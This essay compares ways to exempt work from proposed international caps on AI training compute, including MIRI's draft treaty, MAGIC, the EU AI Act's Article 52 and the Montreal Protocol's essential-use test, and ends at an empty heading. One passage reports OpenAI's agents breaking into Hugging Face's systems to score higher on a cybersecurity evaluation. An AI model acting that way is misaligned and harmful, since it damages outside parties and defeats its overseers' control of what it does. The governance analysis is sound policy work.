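# How to design exemptions from a cap on AI training compute

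## Compute caps and treaty exemptions

A compute cap forbids AI training runs above a stated amount of computation. Several research groups have drafted international agreements built on such a cap, reasoning that the most dangerous future AI systems would take very large amounts of computation to create. People will ask to exceed any fixed limit, and one possible response is an exemption, which permits a named case to exceed the limit while it still binds everyone else. No such compute cap is known to be in force, so nobody has yet had to run an exemption procedure for one. Treaties in other fields have run such procedures for decades, and the record is unusually full for the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

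### Training runs and how to count them

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model or trains an existing one further. The model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training software feeds it examples (for a language model, fragments of text called tokens), measures the error in its predictions, slightly adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers call this first stage pretraining. Post-training follows, often using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving problems or for behaving as an assistant should.

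Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or floating-point operations: the number of arithmetic steps it takes. This is a total, and easy to confuse with FLOP/s, the speed at which a chip works. There are two ways to arrive at it. One starts from the model. Each token costs about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections, so

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

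and a model with 50 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about 3×10^24 FLOP. The other starts from the hardware: multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run and by the useful operations each performs per second. The hardware count matters more to a treaty, since an inspector can count chips and days without ever seeing the model.

Compute caps limit the arithmetic used to train a model, although the people who draft them are worried about what the model can do. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains this choice mostly by timing. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be done safely. Developers can estimate the FLOP before a training run starts, but they learn a model's capabilities only after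 training it, when a dangerous model would already exist. Training compute also roughly tracks capability and cost, and outsiders can check it by monitoring the specialised chips that large runs need.

MIRI acknowledges several weaknesses in its proposed cap. Better data and algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. Researchers understand the effect of pretraining compute fairly well, but they know much less about the effect of compute used in post-training or in answering questions. The rules for counting compute still have gaps. Most seriously, nobody knows how many FLOP it would take to train a dangerous model. MIRI calls its own figure a gamble and argues for a low one by comparing the situation to driving in fog, knowing there is a cliff somewhere ahead.

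A FLOP count also doesn't show what a model is for. A model for folding proteins and a model for writing malware can take the same amount of compute to train, so a cap will forbid some harmless runs. The most sympathetic requests for exemption will be for those runs.

### What four proposals would forbid

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four specify a compute threshold above which training would be illegal, while the rest concentrate on verification. The four with a threshold are MIRI's draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

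| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Licence or monitoring above | Thresholds for computing capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring above 16 H100 chips |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | None given | None given |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP/s, ban above 10^19 |
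| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | Licence above 10^18 FLOP/s, ban above 10^20 |

The strictest and loosest limits differ by a factor of a thousand and would serve quite different purposes. The strictest, 10^24 FLOP, is less than the compute used to train some existing models. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4×10^24 and gpt-oss-120B at about 5×10^24. Their draft would let people keep using such models but ban training new ones with that much compute. This is a precaution meant to keep new models behind the 2025 frontier. MIRI estimates that a training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

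A limit of 10^27 FLOP leaves developers far more room, perhaps too much. In early December 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that most of the models it had released that year used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong forum post, called this really bad news for agreements that depend on monitoring compute, because clusters too small to monitor might soon be enough for dangerous work. A commenter replied that "most" is compatible with the largest Claude models having used more. Even so, a 10^27 cap would have allowed most of that year's Claude releases.

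The height of the cap also determines who applies for exemptions. The applicants would be a few of the richest companies in the world if the cap were 10^27 FLOP, but could include any university or hospital group with a few million dollars to spend if it were 10^24.

### The pacing debate in December 2026

No government has adopted such a cap, though the companies that would be subject to one have spent the second half of 2026 arguing about how to slow down. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) quotes the letter's request that the US government support international work on technical and institutional tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. This request leaves open which limit to choose.

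The letter followed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its training. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

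Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took up the letter's phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that their governments then seek to coordinate with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". White reported support from Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called it fearmongering.

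Later that month, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Kanchwala adds in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that it creates no legally binding rules.

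Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) outlined legislation that would let the government block a training run that posed an unacceptable risk to the public. It would also require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to build better ones. Amodei still regards stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

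In the same essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), no incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, is less impressed. Modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic delayed the run on its own authority and will not need anyone's permission to resume pretraining.

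Much recent technical work proposes limiting something other than the size of a training run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want to restrict the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, from 66 to 20 percent in their example. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before post-training. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf on 4 December but listed three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. The measure doesn't account for reinforcement learning, so a model could become much more capable in post-training without its recorded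 loss changing. A FLOP cap can count the compute used in both pretraining and post-training.

### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987, after research had linked the loss of stratospheric ozone to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. The treaty limits how much of each listed chemical a country may produce and consume, where consumption means production plus imports minus exports. The original list included CFCs and the halons used in fire extinguishers, and the pesticide methyl bromide was added in 1992. The limits bind the treaty's Parties, which now include every UN member state and the European Union. Each Party is responsible for its national total and regulates its own companies through domestic law. The Parties can tighten the schedule of limits and grant exemptions at the annual Meeting of the Parties.

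The first version of the treaty required only cuts. In the early 1990s the Parties turned the cuts into phase-outs, which for industrialised countries meant no new halons from 1994, no CFCs from 1996 and, after a later decision, no methyl bromide from 2005. Developing countries got later dates. Substitutes arrived quickly for most uses but slowly for a few, including the inhalers that used CFCs to deliver asthma medicine. The Parties kept the dates and let particular uses continue past them, in quantities they approved, rather than delay the phase-out for everyone until every use had a substitute. They defined these exemptions as "essential uses" for CFCs, halons and similar substances in Decision IV/25 of 1992, and as "critical uses" for methyl bromide in Decision IX/6 of 1997.

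### Exemptions, licences, exclusions and new limits

An exemption lifts a prohibition for one applicant and one purpose, usually for a fixed time, and leaves it otherwise in force. The default is refusal, so the applicant has to show why its case differs from all the others. Debates about AI limits often confuse exemptions with three other ways of making a large training run lawful.

A licence covers activity that the rules accept under certain conditions. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, a developer needs advance approval for any run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP and must accept monitoring, but runs of that size are normal under the treaty, and a developer that meets the conditions can expect approval. Amodei's proposed power to block dangerous runs is even less like an exemption, because the government has to make the case against the run.

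A categorical exclusion requires no application. The drafters exempt a class of activity from the limit in advance, and anyone whose work fits the description may proceed. MIRI says it invites such carve-outs from its agreement for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. The dispute is then over how to define the class and who checks that a run described as medical really is.

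Under MIRI's draft, the Parties can also change the limit itself. Raising a cap from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would let every developer use up to ten times as much training compute, whatever its purpose or safety record.

### A request for 3×10^24 FLOP

Suppose that a cap of 10^24 FLOP is in force and that a public health consortium asks to exceed it. The consortium wants to train a model that predicts the side effects of drugs, and it needs 3×10^24 FLOP, three times the limit. It would use H100s, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, each performing about 4×10^14 useful operations a second:

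3×10^24 ÷ (4×10^14) = 7.5×10^9 chip-seconds, or some 87,000 chip-days

The run would take 43 days on 2,000 chips, assuming each chip runs at roughly 40 percent of its rated peak in 16-bit arithmetic, which is typical for a large run. MIRI assumes a higher speed per chip. It estimates that 16 H100s would need 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, which implies about 10^15 operations a second each. At that rate the consortium would finish in about 17 days. At MIRI's price of around a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP, the computing would cost about three million dollars.

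Of the four proposals, only the MIRI draft would forbid this run. The run is well under the 10^25 limit proposed by Al Ramiah and colleagues. *A Narrow Path* would also permit a run of this size, but the consortium would need a licence for the cluster because its 2,000 chips, working at a combined 8×10^17 FLOP/s, would exceed that proposal's 10^17 threshold for computing capacity.

A licence cannot authorise the consortium's training run, because licences only cover training up to the 10^24 cap. A carve-out for medical technology might allow the run without any review, if the definition covers predicting side effects. Raising the cap to 3×10^24 would allow it, but would also allow any company to train a general-purpose model of the same size. An exemption could allow only this run.

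The request is sympathetic but hard to grant. The consortium is asking for three-quarters of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, which is enough to train a capable general-purpose language model, and the FLOP figure on the application would be the same if that were the real plan. The consortium also has a lawful alternative if the cap follows the MIRI draft, which lets people post-train existing models with up to 10^23 FLOP. That is a thirtieth of the compute requested, and the applicant would know much better than the reviewers whether it is enough to predict side effects well.

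## What proposed caps say about exceeding the limit

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the health consortium would have to rely on the fourth paragraph of Article IV, the article on AI training. That paragraph allows "specific carveouts" for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that the Director-General, who heads the treaty's technical agency, deems safe. A carve-out can let people train above the cap under the agency's oversight. It can also create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

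### Two versions of MIRI's carve-out clause

The treaty appears in an online draft and, revised, in the latest version of the paper by Scher and colleagues. Both versions list the same activities but assign the decisions to different people.

| | Online draft | Latest version of the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises a carve-out | The treaty's agency, after a two-thirds vote of the Executive Council | The Coalition Technical Body, unless a member of the Executive Council vetoes it |
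| Who approves a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | The agency | American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, in writing |
| Effect of 30 days' silence on such a run | Approval, unless the agency has asked for more time | None; the run cannot start without written approval |

The Executive Council is the small group of states that governs the agreement. In the later version it starts with two members, the United States and China, and each can veto any decision of the technical body. The online draft's two-thirds rule would have the same effect on a council of two, since both members would have to agree. On a council of fifteen, however, ten votes would be enough to approve a carve-out under the online draft, even if the United States or China objected, while under the later version any one member could block it.

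The later version also allows exemptions when governments do nothing. A two-thirds vote fails if nobody votes, but under the veto system the technical body could authorise a run above the cap without any government voting for it. The council has no deadline for its veto, so a developer might be weeks into an exempted run when a veto arrived.

Under the 30-day rule in the online draft, a state reports a planned run in advance, provides the training code and an estimate of the FLOP, and gives the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency hasn't replied after 30 days, the run counts as approved. But the agency can extend the period any number of times by giving notice that it needs longer. A state that thinks the delay is excessive can appeal to the Director or the Executive Council. The rule does not apply to runs above 10^24 FLOP, so a request for an exemption could go unanswered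 for a year without anyone gaining the right to train.

Scher and colleagues replaced the rule with the two inspectors, either of whom can withhold approval or demand changes. The inspectors must also check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. This fits poorly with the carve-out clause. The clause still offers some runs a presumption of approval from the technical body, but that presumption does not bind the inspectors. Read literally, the inspection rule requires both inspectors' signatures for every run above 10^22 FLOP, including a run that a carve-out has allowed to pass 10^24. The consortium would therefore need authorisation from the technical body, no veto from either government, both signatures and a training method on the approved list.

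Neither version sets out a procedure for applying for an exemption. States report the smaller runs, so a company or a hospital group would presumably have to go through its government. The clause attaches carve-outs to activities, which suggests a categorical exclusion for every run in medical technology, but the word "specific" could also allow an exemption for the consortium's run alone. In the later version, "deemed safe by the Director-General" might apply to everything on the list or only to the "other activities" at the end. If it applies only to those, medical technology would need no finding of safety.

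The clause sets no upper limit on an authorised run and no end date for a carve-out. By contrast, the Director-General's emergency changes to a FLOP threshold lapse after thirty days unless the council approves them. Article IV does not require the technical body to give reasons, and rejected applicants have no stated right of appeal.

The clause also doesn't mention the separate limit on post-training, which would matter to the consortium. Its lawful alternative was to post-train an existing model with up to 10^23 FLOP, but it might find that it needed 3×10^23. The clause lets the technical body authorise runs "larger than the Strict Threshold", which is 10^24 FLOP, and grant a presumption of approval below that. A carve-out might therefore clearly permit the larger and riskier run while leaving it unclear whether the smaller one is allowed.

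A paragraph about violations creates another way past the cap. A state that discovers a run above the limit must report and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. This rule lets the technical body approve the rest of an illegal run without finding that the run belongs to any exempt activity, although it was presumably meant as a safeguard. A developer could therefore do better by starting a run without permission and seeking approval afterwards than by asking first.

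### MAGIC, the single exempt laboratory

An earlier group of proposals would give one institution a standing exemption and refuse everyone else. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed an international laboratory that would be the only organisation in the world allowed to train models above a compute threshold, with a suggested value of 10^24 FLOP. States would join by treaty, share the benefits, and require cloud companies to refuse anyone else's runs above that threshold. The laboratory would be isolated from the internet, and its staff would undergo background checks and work in separate compartments.

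The companion policy paper *Taking control* (2023) adds a lower threshold, above which companies could train only if they gave a regulator affirmative evidence that the risk was acceptably low. Companies could not train above the upper threshold, whatever evidence they had. MAGIC could build more powerful systems once its researchers and "world leaders" had compelling evidence that they could do so safely. The paper gives no procedure for how those leaders would decide, and Hausenloy and colleagues give no voting rule either. MAGIC would also set and revise the upper threshold, so the one exempt laboratory would decide how much compute its potential rivals could use.

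The treaty text that accompanied these papers contains no such exemption. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) would have states prohibit civilian and military AI systems above 10^24 FLOP and negotiate the creation of an international agency to research "highly powerful" AI and learn how to control it. The agency could lift the threshold if it acquired compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. But the draft doesn't exempt the agency from the threshold, and it is hard to see where that evidence would come from if the agency had to obey it.

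One reader of the treaty draft thought it was right to leave out MAGIC. The case for a cap is that nobody knows how to build very powerful AI safely, which is as true of an international consortium as of OpenAI or an army. If the cap is so low that exceeding it is safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own important projects. If it is high enough that exceeding it is dangerous, then it is dangerous for MAGIC too. Governments might also accept a ban that applies to everyone because everyone could die, but they are less likely to accept one that binds them and exempts a group considered more responsible.

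Part of the answer is that the number of laboratories matters even if all of them are equally ignorant. Hausenloy and colleagues cite an estimate by the compute researcher Lennart Heim that perhaps 30 actors could assemble enough chips to train a state-of-the-art model in 2023. Suppose that each trained one such model, and that each run carried an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be

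1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26 percent

against 1 percent for a single laboratory making a single run. This is a good argument against thirty laboratories, but it doesn't show that one is better than none.

The better reply is that the exempt laboratory, MAGIC, would first try to build provably safe systems no more capable than GPT-4, and then ones no more capable than the strongest models available. It would move on to more capable systems only if that worked, and would otherwise stop building and wait for new evidence. A cap in FLOP forbids this first stage along with all other training above the limit, even though people had already built models that capable without catastrophe. This is a drawback, because somebody has to find out when the cap can safely end. Even Scher and colleagues, who reject a joint project as a substitute for halting, include a globally monitored AI development project among the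 possible conditions for lifting their restrictions.

This answers the dilemma only for work at a capability level that the world already has. The first step beyond that level depends entirely on the proof of safety, which *Taking control* concedes AI experts do not know how to provide. The early stage also carries a risk. If MAGIC found ways to get the same capability from smaller models and the methods leaked, other developers could apply them to the largest models and make those much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise this and would vet results before sharing them even with researchers from member states. The exemption is defensible as long as MAGIC really would stop, but the proposal gives nobody outside MAGIC a clear power to make it stop.

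### Licences with a ceiling

*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would meet most of the demand for large runs by licensing them. The licensed range in each is 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten found that both proposals require the developer to hold a licence and an authority to approve the run before training starts. *A Narrow Path* would also make providers of computing power check who their customers are.

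Licences would cover training runs from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOP, so fewer developers would need an exemption than under MIRI's cap. A licence would still not allow training above 10^27 FLOP.

Anyone hoping for an exemption would also have to reckon with the limits on computing capacity. *A Narrow Path* would forbid clusters faster than 10^19 FLOP/s. Running without a break at full speed, the fastest lawful cluster would take

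10^27 ÷ 10^19 = 10^8 seconds

or a little over three years, just to reach the training cap. An exemption from the training cap alone would be worth very little to a developer who then had to wait more than three years to use it. Aguirre's capacity limit is ten times higher, and the fastest lawful cluster would reach the cap in 116 days. An exemption procedure for either scheme would have to specify which of the two limits it lifted.

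### Separating safety research from capabilities research

MIRI's list of possible carve-outs starts with safety evaluations. Few exceptions sound easier to justify, but research meant to make a model safer often makes it more capable too. The AI Futures Project ran into this problem in 2026 while designing limits on how companies divide up their compute. A company would escape those limits if its work counted as something other than capabilities research.

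In August, Lifland and colleagues proposed that frontier companies spend, for example, at least 70 percent of their compute on serving outside customers and 25 percent on safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for capabilities research. They doubted that a regulator could reliably tell safety research from capabilities research, since companies know far more about their own work and most projects mix both. They therefore proposed requiring companies to publish the research done with their safety allocation. A company that used this allocation to improve its models would pay the whole cost of the compute and then have to share the results with its competitors.

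The safety minimum would start at around 5 percent, low enough that it would do little harm if companies spent all of it on capabilities. Results and code would be public, with a few exceptions approved in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. A researcher who wanted to withhold more could appeal to outside auditors, who would be instructed to make sure that any capabilities progress was made public. If this produced safety progress without too much capabilities progress, the minimum would rise.

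One drawback of this method is that companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid publishing it, which would make the experiments less relevant to the models that matter. Lifland and colleagues also don't expect publication to remove the overlap between safety and capabilities work. In their projections, they assume that the safety work advances capabilities as much as another 5 percent of compute would, which doubles the effective capabilities budget.

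The scheme that Dean and Larsen published in November goes back to classifying work, and counts work towards the capabilities cap if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. AI systems and human reviewers would sort a company's logged computing jobs, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. To make misclassification easier to spot, the company would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random but with larger projects more likely to be picked. An outside auditor would check the disclosure. Dean and Larsen think additional safeguards could keep the error to about 6 percent even if companies were under strong pressure to cheat.

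The audit has to cover all of a company's compute, including the part that is supposedly exempt. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) explains that a company can defeat almost any restriction on AI research by doing the forbidden work on compute that nobody is effectively monitoring.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a fuller definition and say that its boundaries are fuzzy. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let through work that speeds up AI progress. They note that the simplest rule would be to count everything an AI company does. They allow exceptions partly so that companies can use the remaining compute on safety, but suggest removing the exceptions for narrow safety work and narrow product development if these prove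 too hard to judge. Lifland and colleagues take the same view of another of their options, under which companies could use only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. They would ideally exempt testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop these exemptions if companies could game them too easily.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Among the constant-share rules it tested, committing to a share before anyone knows how well the safety research will work has little downside unless that research also advances capabilities. In this model, the overlap between safety and capabilities research is therefore the thing to worry about, but a calibrated simulation can't show how large that overlap is in practice.

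The strict default would suit a FLOP cap poorly, because it would be most likely to reject the safety projects that are most likely to apply for an exemption. Researchers who ask to exceed a cap for the sake of safety will often want to train a larger model and test whether a safety method still works on it. Dean and Larsen count training a more capable model as capabilities work, whatever the developer hopes to learn from it. Most other safety research, such as probing or monitoring existing models, can stay below the cap. Publication might reduce misuse of the compute, but it wouldn't make the larger model less dangerous.

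### Article 52 of the EU AI Act

The nearest procedure in existing law is in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act allows training runs of any size but places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". They must evaluate and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Article 52 lets the developer try to rebut the presumption.

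The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it. With the notification, which can come before training ends, it may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Its arguments must be "sufficiently substantiated", and it bears the burden of proof. The Commission decides without a vote of the member states. If the arguments don't persuade the Commission, the model stays in the systemic-risk group.

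Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. The presumption holds in the meantime, so a slow decision disadvantages the developer. Developers of models that the Commission designated on its own initiative, or after an alert from its scientific panel, have a separate route. They can ask for a reassessment after six months if they have objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission refuses, they must wait another six months before asking again.

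These rules are far more definite than MIRI's carve-out clause. A developer knows when to apply, to whom, and what it has to prove, although Article 52 doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. No developer is publicly known to have rebutted the presumption, so there is no known example to follow. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but Article 52 doesn't expressly require it to publish the arguments it accepts or rejects, so the only public sign of a successful rebuttal might be a model's absence from the list.

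Copying the procedure into a compute cap would raise the stakes of a mistake. If the Commission wrongly accepts a developer's arguments, it can still designate the model later and impose the duties then, but if the technical body under MIRI's draft wrongly allows a run, the dangerous model already exists by the time anyone finds out. The two systems would also attract different applicants. Article 51 covers only general-purpose models, so a developer whose model only predicted drug side effects would have no presumption to rebut, however much compute it used. MIRI's cap applies to narrow and general models alike, so that developer would have to ask for an exemption.

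## The test a request must pass

Article 52 tests for danger, as does MIRI's carve-out clause, so far as it has a test. Neither requires a developer to show that anyone needs the model. The Montreal Protocol's exemptions instead require the applicant to show need, and safety is not part of the test because the chemical is already known to destroy ozone.

### Essential uses

The Parties agreed their test for CFCs, halons and similar substances in 1992. Under the United Nations Environment Programme's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society", including cultural and intellectual life. There must also be no available alternative that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

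A use that meets both conditions is essential, but a country may produce or import the chemical for it only if users have taken all economically feasible steps to minimise the use and its emissions, and existing stocks can't supply enough of the chemical at adequate quality. A stock is material that has already been made and stored or recycled, and an organised stock is called a bank.

Governments apply on behalf of their companies, in requests called nominations. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), the Protocol's standing body of technical experts, checks each nomination against every part of the test. It then makes a recommendation to the Meeting of the Parties, which decides.

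In its early reviews, TEAP hardly needed the clause about health and society to turn requests down. UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1994 Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Report* (1994) lists failed nominations for uranium enrichment, furniture adhesives and wasp sprays, among others. TEAP's general reasons were that many applicants could use alternatives already on sale and in use elsewhere for similar purposes, and that in most cases stocks would cover the need. It recommended only three uses: inhalers, certain steps in making the Space Shuttle's rocket motors, and laboratory analysis. UNEP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005) records only one addition by then, a halon for firefighting in Russia.

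The word "available" was harder to apply than it looks. Police laboratories used a CFC solvent to develop fingerprints. TEAP found feasible substitutes on the market, but it didn't know whether courts would accept fingerprints developed with them by 1996. It declined to recommend the exemption and left the question of court acceptance to the Parties.

Inhalers in general had long passed the test, but the Parties later decided that any CFC inhaler approved after 2000 had to meet the criteria as an individual product.

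### Critical uses

In 1997 the Parties gave the pesticide methyl bromide its own test, in UNEP's *Decision IX/6*. Growers use methyl bromide to kill pests in the soil before planting, and millers use it to fumigate buildings. Few of them could argue that society would stop functioning without it.

| | Essential use (CFCs, halons) | Critical use (methyl bromide) |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | Necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society | Losing the chemical would cause "significant market disruption" |
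| Who judges importance | TEAP advises and the Parties decide | The government making the nomination |
| Alternatives | None available that is feasible and acceptable | None available to the user that is feasible, acceptable and suited to the crops and circumstances |
| Minimising use | All economically feasible steps | All technically and economically feasible steps |
| Stocks | Too small or of too poor a quality | Too small or of too poor a quality |
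| Research on alternatives | No duty in the 1992 decision, but the Parties later asked companies making CFC inhalers to show ongoing research | An industrialised country must have research programmes in place |

Commercial loss can satisfy the critical-use test for methyl bromide, and the government requesting the exemption decides whether the loss is serious enough. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel reviews everything in the nomination except that decision. UNEP's *Handbook on Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2005) keeps the burden of proof on the nominating government but only invites it to include information on how it determined that the market would suffer.

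The wording on alternatives also helps applicants. When TEAP reviewed the 1994 nominations for essential uses, it counted against applicants the fact that someone elsewhere had already switched to a substitute. But a methyl bromide user could answer that the substitute didn't suit its own soil, climate or crop. In UNEP's *Decision Ex.II/1*, the Parties accepted that feasible alternatives existed for most uses, but not always in the circumstances of the nominations. The technical committee for methyl bromide was also supposed to recommend the exemption if a government hadn't registered a substitute pesticide and no other feasible option existed.

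Economic feasibility was also open to argument. The handbook lists measures such as the loss per hectare and the changes in gross revenue and profit margin, but it doesn't set how large a loss makes an alternative infeasible. The reviewers worked from the method the applicant's government had submitted.

A government can still apply the looser test strictly. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (2013), a notice inviting applications for 2016, explains how the agency judged each use in its previous round. The agency found no sign that golf courses would suffer a significant market disruption, and most of the dried fruit and nut industry had moved to another fumigant without such a disruption. The United States nominated only strawberries, fresh dates and dry-cured ham for 2015, all of which would have been unlikely to qualify under the stricter test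 in Decision IV/25.

### The halon refusals

Halons put out fires without soaking or coating the equipment they protect. They were the first chemicals to reach their phase-out date, in 1994, so governments applied the essential-use test to them first.

In May 1993 the British government told Parliament that six uses of halon met all the criteria (Hansard, 1993). Four were in aviation: cockpits and cabins, cargo compartments, engines, and airport fire engines. The other two were locomotives and offshore oil and gas installations. The government expected to need about 30 tonnes of new halon for 1994, compared with national consumption of about 1,500 tonnes in 1990.

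TEAP's specialists on halons disagreed two months later. UNEP's *Executive Summary of the 1993 Report of the Halons Technical Options Committee* (1993) compares the requests with the bank of existing halon. Applicants from all countries requested less than 200 tonnes of halon 1301, which is used to flood enclosed spaces, while equipment due for retirement in 1994 would release about 5,400 tonnes. They requested about 85 tonnes of halon 1211, which is used in portable extinguishers, and could expect 1,200 tonnes.

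The committee also found feasible alternatives for computer rooms, archives and museums. It found none for aircraft engines, or for suppressing explosions around the crews of combat vehicles. Those uses failed the test only because banked halon could supply them. The committee never decided whether any use was essential, and it advised against listing essential applications because a list might slow the move away from halons. It feared that exemptions would weaken the effort to build banks and develop replacements.

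Some of the most plausible applicants did not apply. No aircraft manufacturer asked for an exemption, and NASA and the armed forces of several countries chose to rely on banked halon. Britain took the criteria seriously, but in May it wrongly concluded that the bank couldn't meet six of its needs. By October it had withdrawn its nominations because its users' consortium could supply recycled halon, as a minister explained in Hansard (1993). This error is a good reason to have somebody other than the applicant's government check the stocks.

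In UNEP's *Decision V/14*, the Parties to the Montreal Protocol allowed no new halon production for 1994, citing the availability of alternatives and existing stocks. They refused again for 1995 in UNEP's *Decision VI/8*.

Russia was the exception. UNEP's *Report of the Tenth Meeting of the Open-Ended Working Group* (1994) records its delegate saying that Russia had large banks of halon but couldn't recycle them, and would have to keep producing halon in 1995. The secretariat replied that it was too late to process a nomination for that year. Russia then obtained exemptions for halon 2402 covering 1996 to 2000. The exemption for 1998 was 255 tonnes, according to UNEP's *Annex VI*.

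Belevtcev and Kunina's 2001 conference paper, *Five-Year Experience of Halon 2402 Reclaiming*, explains why Russia couldn't simply switch to halon substitutes. Its firefighting systems couldn't use them, no Russian factory made them at scale, and using them cost at least four times as much as using reclaimed halon. Belevtcev and Kunina worked for a company that sold reclaimed halon, so the cost comparison deserves some caution. They also estimate that existing Russian systems held 8,000 to 10,000 tonnes of halon 2402. Russia therefore had plenty of halon but lacked the means to recover it. Their company began reclaiming it in 1999, and halon production stopped in December 2000.

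The bank that justified the refusals is now shrinking. UNEP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) estimates that halon 1301 will run out around 2035, give or take four years. The world still has roughly 31,000 tonnes, but most of it is in working systems or in reserves that other users intend to keep. When one of those systems leaks or discharges, its owner refills it from the available part of the bank, which TEAP puts at about 4,000 to 9,000 tonnes. The latest plausible run-out date is now 2039, down from 2056 in the 2015 analysis.

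In 1993 the halon committee expected the bank to last until at least 2034, 40 years after production ended. That forecast looks about right, partly because developing countries could keep making halons until 2010 under UNEP's *Annex A*. But that may not be long enough for aviation, because aircraft engines and cargo compartments still depend on halon 1301 and TEAP expects no more new agents to reach the market for at least ten years. The bank may have slowed the search for replacements, as the committee feared exemptions would.

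In 2025 the International Civil Aviation Organization encouraged states to support an essential-use nomination for halon in cargo compartments. TEAP has suggested that the Parties consider whether the nomination process would need to change first. Each country would normally nominate its own quantity for each year, but TEAP doesn't think individual countries can work out their aviation needs that way. Airlines have their halon systems serviced at 123 major sites around the world, so a country's fleet might get much of its halon abroad.

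### Stocks and alternatives for a training run

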